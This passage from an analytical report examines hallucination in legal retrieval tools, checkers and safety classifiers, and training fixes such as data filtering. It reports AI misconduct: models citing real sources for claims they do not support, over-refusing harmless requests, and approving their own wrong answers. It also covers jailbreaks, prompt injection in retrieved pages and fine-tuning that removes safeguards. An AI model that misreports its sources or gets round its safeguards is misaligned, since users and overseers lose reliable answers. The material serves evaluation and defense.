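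Retrieval can return a document that is on the right subject but out of date. In one test, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws two years after the Supreme Court overruled it. The case it cited was real and still valid but described the old rule. Filtering out overruled cases doesn't necessarily fix this. Westlaw's product seemed to omit citations to cases Westlaw had flagged as bad law while still repeating what those cases said. If so, lawyers had no source to check for the statements most likely to be wrong.

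The model can misread a document even when retrieval finds a suitable one. Westlaw's product cited the Supreme Court's decision in Robers v. United States for the opposite of what the court had held. In another answer, it attributed a defendant's announcement to the court that had described it.

Finally, the question may contain a mistake. One test question wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalizing same-sex marriage, and Ask Practical Law AI did not correct the mistake and added more false details. A citation in the question can also make a model less reliable. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) reports that attaching a real or invented citation to a claim raised hallucination across seven models when averaged over true and false claims. On false claims, however, an invented citation made three of the models more careful.

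### The "hallucination-free" products

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that RAG cut hallucinations in Westlaw's product "to nearly zero". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters had bought, promised that its assistant did not make up facts. Magesh and colleagues found no published evidence for any of these claims.

The LexisNexis claim depends on a narrow meaning of "hallucination". A linked citation leads to a real document, but that document may be irrelevant or contradict the answer. The researchers point out that if linking to a real document were enough, a product that linked every answer to Brown v. Board of Education would also be hallucination-free. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

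The wider definition fits the errors seen in court. A public tracker that Demir cites lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. Most probably involve general chatbots, but in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

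Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions based on the products' answers. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 about particular places or recent changes in the law, 30 about simple facts of cases, and 22 with a false premise. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. A separate grader who rechecked 48 answers agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

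An answer counted as incomplete if the product declined, missed the point or gave correct information without a source. The last column leaves those answers out, and its figures are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
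| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 18% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it so rarely gave a full answer. It searches articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not cases and statutes, so it often found no relevant material. Answer length also partly explains Westlaw's high rate. Its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to include an error.

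The two products also hallucinated for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. An answer could have several causes, and the researchers had to infer them from the documents that the products listed. Still, better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw.

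All three products hallucinated less often than OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers ran without documents. This is encouraging for retrieval, but the comparison doesn't isolate retrieval's effect. Westlaw's product appears to use GPT-4, whereas LexisNexis published few technical details. The researchers also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to guess at questions it would otherwise have declined to answer. Among complete answers, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

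When the study first appeared, LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, objected in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that the researchers had not contacted the company and that its own data "suggests a much lower rate of hallucination". The article, from a news service that LexisNexis owns, gives no figure. The company's data could well show a lower rate, because lawyers' everyday questions may be easier than the researchers' deliberately difficult test. The researchers say their figures do not estimate the error rate across all legal queries. A figure from LexisNexis would be useful only if the company also disclosed its questions and its definition of a hallucination.

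Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product, because Ask Practical Law AI was not designed for research on cases and statutes. It recommended Westlaw AI-Assisted Research instead, though it had refused the researchers access to that product three times. The company then gave them access, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

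### Later tests of legal retrieval

The products have changed since 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Afane, Hariri and colleagues tested newer tools from both companies that compare the laws of all fifty states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people collect benefits while starting a business. The answer key came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling.

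They also tested STARA, a research tool built for statutes. STARA records where each provision sits in the legal code, adds the definitions and cross-references it depends on, and uses a language model to judge whether each candidate provision is relevant. In the table, precision is the share of a system's Yes answers that were right, and recall is the share of true Yes cases that the system found.

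| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering Yes | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Standard RAG, from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, corrected answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The commercial tools made opposite errors. Westlaw AI answered Yes too readily, often because it found a law on a related subject. For example, it treated statutes about deducting child support from benefits as authority to deduct food stamp debts. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws that existed. Both errors lower accuracy, but the first can lead a lawyer to cite a law that doesn't apply, while the second can leave a lawyer unaware of one that does.

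Some of the baseline figures conflict. Standard RAG's accuracy is 70% in the abstract but 66% in the results table. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for always answering Yes is 73% in the introduction but 67% in the table. The table's F1 score matches its precision of 50% and recall of 100%, since 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) is 67%. With either accuracy figure, standard RAG did better than both commercial tools.

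STARA's corrected score of 92% is not comparable with the commercial tools' 58% and 64%, because Afane and colleagues did not recheck those tools' answers in full. When they checked STARA's 181 apparent false Yes answers, 135 turned out to be right, because the Department of Labor had missed those laws. Correcting the answer key would raise Westlaw AI's score wherever it had also found a missed law, and lower Lexis+ AI's wherever it had received credit for wrongly answering No. On three kinds of question, the researchers did check every tool's apparent false Yes answers. Seven of STARA's nine proved right, compared with three of eight for Lexis+ AI and five of 47 for Westlaw AI. A full correction is therefore unlikely to close the gap.

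Some of the researchers helped build STARA, and one of them, Daniel Ho, also worked on the 2024 product test, so an independent repeat would be useful. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanations that the other systems received. This put the tool at a disadvantage, but its customers face the same limit.

Searching more thoroughly improved accuracy. On 24 questions, Lexis+ AI was 66% accurate when it searched all fifty states at once and 83% accurate when it searched three at a time, and half of its answers changed. STARA needs about 50 minutes to answer one question for fifty states, even with four searches running in parallel, while the commercial companies promise results in minutes. STARA also used keyword filters to save computing time, and these sometimes removed laws with unusual wording. It searched only statutes,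 so it could not find rules that states such as Utah and Oregon set by regulation.

These studies compared whole products, which differ in many ways. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared systems that used the same model with different search methods, including BM25, which matches keywords, and E5, which matches meaning through embeddings. The main test had 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and an outside legal expert wrote another 71.

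They split each answer into single claims and sorted the faulty ones into contradictions and unsupported details. If a source gives a company 72 hours to report a data breach, an answer of "30 days" contradicts it. An answer of "72 hours, by registered post" adds an unsupported detail, which may or may not be true. The table gives the share of answers with at least one faulty claim.

| Model and search method | Unsupported or contradicted | Contradicted only | Expert's questions, unsupported or contradicted |
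|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 20.1% | 10.7% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5 with E5 | 36.2% | 5.3% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4 with BM25 | 30.9% | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4 with E5 | 20.1% | 11.4% | 4.2% |

Switching GPT-5 from keyword search to embeddings raised its share of faulty answers from 20.1% to 36.2%, a difference of 24 answers that chance is unlikely to explain. The same switch lowered GPT-4's share by more than 10 percentage points. Neither search method was better for both models, so a company that changes its model may need to choose its search method again.

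The other columns also favour E5 for GPT-5, but by only eight answers in one and three in the other, so those reversals could be chance. The first two columns are also not fully consistent. Every contradicted claim should count in the broader measure, yet some systems in the study have a higher rate for contradictions alone. For example, on questions about Luxembourg's civil code, GPT-5 with BM25 scored 8.3% on the broad measure and 16.6% on the narrow one. The two measures probably come from different procedures, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake.

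False premises were a bigger problem here than in the 2024 test, where Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's product and GPT-4 often corrected them. GPT-5 with BM25 gave faulty answers to 31% of the expert's GDPR questions that had a false premise and 16% of the general ones. Only 26 questions had a false premise, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Das and colleagues conclude that better retrieval alone is unlikely to be enough, and that models must also stay closer to their sources and check the assumptions in a question.

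### Models that search the web themselves

Many current models decide when to search, and can search again after reading the results. This lets them recover from a poor first query, which a simple RAG system can't do. They are very accurate on short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a test whose answer key is wrong about 3% of the time.

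A harder test used 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research papers and programming, followed by further questions in the same conversation. Most of the legal questions came from the 2024 product test. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and a judging program then read the cited sources in full. Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer, hallucinated about 60% of the time without web search and about 30% with it.

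Search thus halved the rate, but it remained high, and many of the remaining errors cited real sources for claims those sources don't support. One model, for example, correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said that its questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. The judging program agreed with human graders on 88% of such content checks, so the 30% is approximate. Outside programming, it is also a share of claims, whereas the 2024 study counted answers, so the two rates are not comparable.

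Newer Claude models have since replaced Opus 4.5 and may do better, but Demir cites a study in which invented citations did not decline steadily across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

Two other results from 2026 show that the effect of retrieval depends heavily on what the model searches. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports on models asked to label medical terms with codes from SNOMED, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. Without retrieval, 11% to 19% of the codes they gave did not exist. With retrieval, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each invented one code. These figures count only invented codes, not real codes assigned to the wrong term.

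*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) describes a similar task without such a catalogue. The researchers asked models to recommend "skills" (add-on packages for AI agents) and told them to check each name by web search first. Even so, 49% of the distinct names Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave were invented, as were 51% of GLM-4.5-Air's and 6.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's. A web search can show that a phrase appears somewhere without showing that a skill of that name exists. The study did not run the same models without search, so search may still have helped.

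### Safer facts, less safe answers

Retrieval can also weaken a model's refusals. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval and found that retrieval could make them more likely to give harmful answers, even when the model was safe on its own and the documents were harmless. Nearly 95% of the retrieved documents were safe, so harmful documents alone could not explain the increase. The researchers suggested that a harmless page on a dangerous subject might lead a model to use harmful information from its training.

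*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested that explanation by controlling which documents the models received. It put 346 harmful questions to five small open models under four conditions: no documents, a Wikipedia page containing the answer, pages on the same subject without the answer, and random harmless pages. A response counted as unsafe if at least two of three safety classifiers judged it unsafe.

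All five models gave unsafe answers most often when they were given a page that contained the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B supplied the correct harmful information for 16% of the questions without documents and 83% with the answer page. Phi-4, the safest model overall, rose from 10% to 41%. Retrieval from an ordinary collection such as Wikipedia can therefore undo refusals that a developer trained into the model, even without an attacker.

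Pages on the same subject had a smaller effect. Unsafe answers stayed near or below the original rate for three models, rose slightly for Phi-4 and rose clearly for Qwen. One Qwen answer opened with a statement that the documents did not contain the information, then gave harmful instructions. This supports the recall explanation for one of the five models.

Random pages produced the fewest unsafe answers, which is evidence against the idea that any long text in the prompt weakens refusals. Some of this apparent safety came from models saying that the documents lacked the information, rather than objecting to the request. Those models may well comply once someone adds a page with that information to the collection.

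The experiment left out the filters and safety instructions that commercial systems usually have, so its rates do not apply to those systems. It still gives companies a reason to repeat safety tests after adding retrieval, because testing a model's refusals without documents does not test the product they sell.

An attacker can plant text in a retrieved web page or file that tells the model to ignore its user. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that many systems do not reliably separate such text from legitimate instructions. They also argue that retrieval can reduce hallucination while increasing misplaced confidence, because a cited document makes an answer seem authoritative even when the passage doesn't support it. They offer no measurements of this, but the legal products are a plausible example, since a lawyer is more likely to notice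 an invented case than a real one whose holding is misstated.

### What a company can claim for retrieval

The evidence supports the claim that retrieval can nearly eliminate invented answers on narrow tasks when a current list contains every valid answer, as it does for medical codes. A company can easily test this by comparing each output with the list. For open questions in law or medicine, retrieval usually lowers the error rate, but errors remain common enough that someone still has to read the sources.

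How much retrieval reduces the rate of false answers depends on the collection, the search method, the model and the questions. The legal studies show that changing any of these can move the result by ten points or more. A safety claim for a RAG product should therefore include the version of each component and the date of the collection. It also needs a rule for updates, because a court can overrule a case after the company's test and make a previously correct answer wrong, even if the software hasn't changed.

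Omissions are the hardest errors to detect. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, observes that a reader can check a citation that is present, but nothing in an answer shows which controlling case the search missed. Finding it requires redoing the research. A checker that compares the answer with the retrieved documents can't detect the missing case either, because it isn't among them. To support a claim about completeness, a company has to test its product on questions for which experts have already found all the relevant law. Even experts can miss some of it. The Department of Labor's lawyers had six months to do this and left out at least 135 entries.

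## How much can a checker that screens answers promise?

A checker that screens requests or answers lowers the share of errors that reach the user, without making the model itself more accurate. It also stops some harmless requests and correct answers. Its value depends on how often the model is wrong, how many of those errors it catches, and how many good answers it stops by mistake. Researchers have measured all three for checkers of factual accuracy, but companies have published much less about the classifiers that guard their most capable models against misuse.

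### Three kinds of checker

A claim verifier splits an answer into single claims and checks each one against a source, such as documents from a search. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) splits claims further and counts a claim as supported only if all its subclaims are. Applying the same rule to a whole answer makes it hard for long answers to pass. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 17% of faultless answers with nine claims.

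A looser rule rejects fewer good answers but lets more errors through. The verifier in *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* judges every statement and automatically fails an answer once 30% of its statements lack support, so an answer with two unsupported statements out of ten may still pass.

An uncertainty check needs no source. The system asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and withholds the answer if the groups disagree too much. The method assumes that a model that is guessing will guess differently each time. A common measure of the disagreement is semantic entropy:

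H = −Σ p(c) · log₁₀ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. With fifteen answers, H is 0 if they all mean the same thing and about 1.18 if no two do. If ten answers identify a scan as CT and five as MRI, H is 0.28. If the fifteen split evenly among three meanings, H is 0.48.

A safety classifier screens for harmful content rather than false content. It checks the request, the answer or both, and blocks the exchange or sends it to another model. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage version. A probe that takes little compute checks the main model's internal activations on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. This adds only about 1% to the compute used, but a harmful exchange that the probe clears never reaches the powerful classifier.

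### What reaches the user

Let e be the model's error rate, r the detection rate (the share of wrong answers that the checker stops) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers that it stops). The share of delivered answers that are wrong is then

e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, so e is 0.2. A checker with r = 0.8 and f = 0.1 stops 16 of the wrong answers and 8 of the 80 correct ones. The user receives 76 answers, 4 of them wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 5.3%. A third of the 24 stopped answers were correct.

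A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. A program that blocked 80% of all answers at random would also catch 80% of the errors, but 20% of the answers it let through would still be wrong, the same share as with no checker. A checker improves the answers that users receive only if its detection rate, r, is higher than its false-alarm rate, f.

The result also depends on what the system does with the 24 withheld answers. It can send them to a person or report that it has no answer. If it reruns the model until an answer passes, the gain can disappear. Suppose the 20 errors come from questions that the model always gets wrong. Each new attempt has a 20% chance of passing the checker, so eventually one does, and users again receive 20 wrong answers in 100.

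The same checker becomes more expensive as the model improves. The table keeps r at 0.8 and f at 0.1.

| Model's error rate | Wrong answers among those delivered | Answers withheld | Correct answers withheld per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.3% | 24% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 1.2% | 13.5% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 0.22% | 10.7% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.022% | 10.1% | 125 |

The checker cuts the error rate by a factor of about four in every row. In the last row, however, it withholds a tenth of all answers to catch fewer than one error per thousand answers. Few products could tolerate that. The developer can set the checker to flag only the clearest cases, but it will then miss more errors.

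### Measured rates

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the counts the formula needs for one verifier. The verifier, a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B model, gives a single verdict on whether an answer contains unsupported content. The test used 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked such content. The verifier correctly flagged 740 answers, wrongly flagged 176, missed 203 and correctly passed 1,581.

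Those counts give a detection rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, almost the same as in the worked example. If a system withheld every flagged answer, the share of answers with unsupported content would fall from 35% to 11%, and users would lose a third of all answers.

The detector had not seen these answers in training, but it had learned from others in the same collection, so it may do worse on unfamiliar material. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors on several collections. On HaluEval, an older test made largely of false answers generated for the purpose, all five had F1 scores above 0.8 and one reached 0.996. All five scored below 0.7 on errors that arose naturally in retrieval systems. On one collection, scores were 0.09 to 0.23 lower for source texts over 5,000 characters than for short ones.

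General-purpose models can also act as verifiers without special training. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested whether they could find errors that researchers had planted in financial statements. Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors and raised no false alarms on 43 clean statements. With samples this small, its true detection rate could be as low as 95% and its false-alarm rate as high as 7%. Four other models wrongly flagged between 21% and 84% of the clean statements. Their arithmetic was usually right, but they mistook gaps in simplified statements for accounting errors. A different prompt might have changed these rates, so a company would need to test the exact model and prompt it uses.

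For uncertainty checks, the best recent figures come from radiology. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, asked two OpenAI models about 500 images from a public test, VQA-Med, and 206 images from routine examinations. Each model answered every question fifteen times at a temperature of 1, and once more at 0.1 for the answer that counted. The system rejected a question if the entropy of its fifteen answers exceeded 0.3. The researchers set this threshold at a quarter of the maximum rather than fitting it to the data.

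The rates below follow from the published accuracies and numbers of answers.

| Model and images | Wrong before | Errors caught | False alarms | Answers withheld | Wrong among those delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, VQA-Med | 37% | 52% | 10% | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, VQA-Med | 41% | 69% | 18% | 39% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, routine examinations | 66% | 49% | 20% | 39% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, routine examinations | 66% | 89% | 80% | 86% | 52% |

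The least useful system had the highest detection rate, 89%. It withheld 86% of its answers, and about half of the rest were wrong. With the same threshold, the false-alarm rate for GPT-4o was 18% on one set of images and 80% on the other, so a company can't assume that a rate measured on one kind of question will hold for another. Both models are now old, and newer ones may have different rates.

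Running the model repeatedly also costs money. Wienholt and colleagues put the price at about $0.72 per question, most of it for the 210 comparisons needed to group fifteen answers by meaning. *Grounding Probes* (2026) cites a more general estimate of five to ten times the cost of generating one answer.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) made a wider comparison in *OpenHalDet*, running sixteen detectors on seventeen datasets. They also found that effectiveness depended on the task, as well as on the model that wrote the answers. Detectors that could read the model's internal values had the highest potential scores, but this access didn't reliably help. The main results use AUC, which combines all thresholds and is the measure Bendre and colleagues applied to contrastive decoding. A product has to run at one threshold, and an AUC doesn't show the detection and false-alarm rates at that threshold.

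### When the checker makes the same mistakes

An uncertainty check cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. GPT-4.1 correctly answered only 16 of the 125 VQA-Med questions about abnormalities in the images. The entropy check withheld 94 answers, and 28 of the 31 it let through were wrong. On these questions, consistent answers were no more likely to be right than inconsistent ones.

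A model that verifies its own answers can have the same weakness. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

Lenient judging alone could produce that figure, so the researchers also had every model judge wrong answers from all six without telling it which model wrote each one. All six were more likely to accept their own errors. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. A model that accepts half of the others' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

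Even when the models worked through the question again without seeing the original answer, they still reached the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. The researchers also let models revise their answers over five rounds, using the verifier's verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that started wrong were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval, while only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

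Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower check. They had the model name a visible feature that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, look for that feature without seeing either answer, and base the verdict on what it found. This check accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best method that re-solved the question independently. All six models were small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, so larger ones may judge themselves better.

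A checker lets more errors through when it shares the model's misconceptions. Suppose that 10 of the 20 wrong answers in the worked example are slips, of which the checker catches 80%, and the other 10 come from shared misconceptions, of which it catches 10%. The overall detection rate is then 45%. The checker passes 11 wrong answers along with 72 correct ones, so the error rate among the answers it passes is 13%, not 5.3%. A test that used only planted slips would still show a detection rate of 80%.

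One remedy is to use a checker from a different developer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 21 models as checkers and found that advanced reasoning models gained most from checking answers by models of another family, less from checking those of their own family, and least from checking their own.

Upgrading the main model can also make a checker less effective. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models' errors are harder to catch because their reasoning is consistent even when the conclusion is wrong, while weaker models more often contradict themselves.

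According to *Grounding Probes*, 9.3% of GPT-4's answers in RAGTruth contain unsupported content. If the Llama-2 detector kept its average rates on those answers, 2.4% of the answers delivered would be faulty. If it caught only half of the faulty answers, the figure would be 5.4%. A company that changes its model therefore has to measure the detection rate again, even if it keeps the same checker.

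### The safety margin

The problem of rare errors is extreme for safety classifiers, because almost all requests to a popular chatbot are harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that an earlier Anthropic system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier catches 90% of those, with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. In a million requests, it would stop 90 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones.

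For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately accepted far more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, and calls these requests the "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through. Harmful and harmless requests can look alike, so a classifier that blocks only obvious cases will miss some harmful ones. Widening the margin raises both r and f. Fable 5 launched with a wider margin than any earlier Claude model.

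Anthropic later described which requests fall inside the margin. It sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk "dual use" (work that could help attackers or defenders), and benign uses. The margin consists largely of low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but also includes some benign work. Anthropic intends to allow many low-risk requests but still blocks a large fraction of them so that fewer high-risk ones get through.

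Sending such requests to a weaker model gives users worse performance. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards sent to Claude Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of the loss in performance.

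Before Fable 5 returned from its June 2026 withdrawal, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block one reported way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure applies only to that technique.

### The biology classifier

A retrained biology classifier replaced Fable 5's very broad original in August 2026. In Anthropic's tests, it reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. The classifier still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, including those from legitimate researchers.

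The 85% is the change in the number of fallbacks. The announcement does not give the share of biology requests the classifier blocked before or after the update, how many of the blocked requests were harmless, or the miss rate (the share of harmful requests that get through). Anthropic says only that it verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

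We cannot work out the miss rate from the drop in fallbacks. Suppose users send a million biology requests, 100 of them harmful. The old classifier blocks 900,000 requests and misses 1 harmful one, while the new classifier blocks 135,000 and misses 10. Fallbacks drop by 85% and misses rise tenfold. If the new classifier missed none, the drop in fallbacks would still be 85%, because 10 more blocked requests would make no visible difference to the total.

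Narrowing a safety margin normally lets more harmful requests through. But Anthropic also says the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could offset that increase.

Anthropic has published more about cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports what share of harmful cybersecurity examples the classifiers flag and how often they block legitimate defensive work. It has no matching section for biology, although the new model uses the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. An overall miss rate for biology would reveal little about which requests get through, though Anthropic may be wary of helping people who want to build weapons.

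The cybersecurity classifiers achieved the highest possible score on the harmful examples. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the test, since a classifier with a true miss rate of 1% could still catch all of 300 examples. Defences scored on fixed test sets can also do much worse against testers who adapt to them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) found that attack success rates rose by 8 to 40 percentage points when testers adapted.

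## Are training fixes more reliable, and which kind of fix lasts longer?

Unlike a checker, a training fix is meant to make the model itself err less often. The evidence that this is a deeper repair is strongest for leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Fixes that retrain a finished model have a more mixed record. Some fade with further training, and others hide a failure or cause a new one.

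### Acting on the cause

In principle, training fixes act on the source of the error, go wherever the weights go, and need no extra program that could break or that a customer could leave out. *AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) points out that separate guard models add delay and can disagree with the model they guard. A guard may block a request that the model would have answered safely, or allow one that the model then answers harmfully.

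Developers have to know what causes a behaviour to fix it at the source. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) argues that, for misaligned behaviour in general, developers must identify the training pressures that make a bad trait more common. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI, describes one such pressure for hallucination.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern a model could use to infer them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

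Later training and testing then discourage the model from admitting ignorance. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns none, so the model always does better by guessing. The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If p is the chance that the answer is right and t is the confidence the developer wants before the model answers, the expected score becomes

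p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6 and should abstain.

OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on the SimpleQA test alongside the paper. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. It gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, and its accuracy was only two points lower. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from training the newer model to abstain.

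*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the reward. It trained open models with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Hallucinations fell by 28.9% compared with models trained on the usual reward for right answers alone. In the formula above, a penalty of 1 corresponds to a t of 0.5, so this reward teaches a model to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A pharmacy would want a much higher threshold and would have to accept more abstentions.

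A badly chosen reward can also make a model refuse too much. When Jampani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with a reward based only on the safety of its final answers, it refused 15.6% of harmless requests. Their own method makes the model write a short hidden plan before each answer, labelling the request as harmless, a jailbreak (an attempt to get around the model's refusals) or an attempt to extract confidential text. A safe answer gains 2 points if the plan is correct but loses half a point if the plan is wrong, so the model is no longer rewarded for refusing everything.

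They tested this on 900 new prompts, a third of each kind. Jailbreaks succeeded 11.6% of the time, compared with 24.0% for a reward that added up the same components, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 11.0% to 2.0%. The model, data and components were identical, so the difference comes from how the reward combined the components. A company that says it has "trained the model to be safe" has therefore told an auditor very little, because jailbreaks can succeed twice as often under one reward as under another built from the same parts.

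### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a fix applied earlier than the others. They removed text about dangerous biology from the training data so that the model never learned it.

The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. A less strict version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and removed 5.0% of that stage's documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

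The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss of general knowledge.

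The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

One of those earlier safeguards, circuit breaking, retrains a finished model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing. At first it did about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the multiple-choice version of the test. Then the researchers trained both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores stayed the same, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

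The Wikipedia result matters more for most companies than the deliberate attack, because companies often train a model further on their own documents. They could accidentally remove a safeguard by doing this, and would not find out unless they repeated the safety tests. O'Brien and colleagues quote an explanation from Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Further training can expose those abilities by removing the wrapper, but it can't uncover knowledge that the model never had.

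Even filtering offers limited protection against a determined attacker. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a few thousand more steps would cost little. Good training material is harder to get (the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make), but an attacker who has it can reuse it. The models were also small and had not been trained to follow instructions. Multiple-choice questions test factual knowledge, not the ability to do laboratory work.

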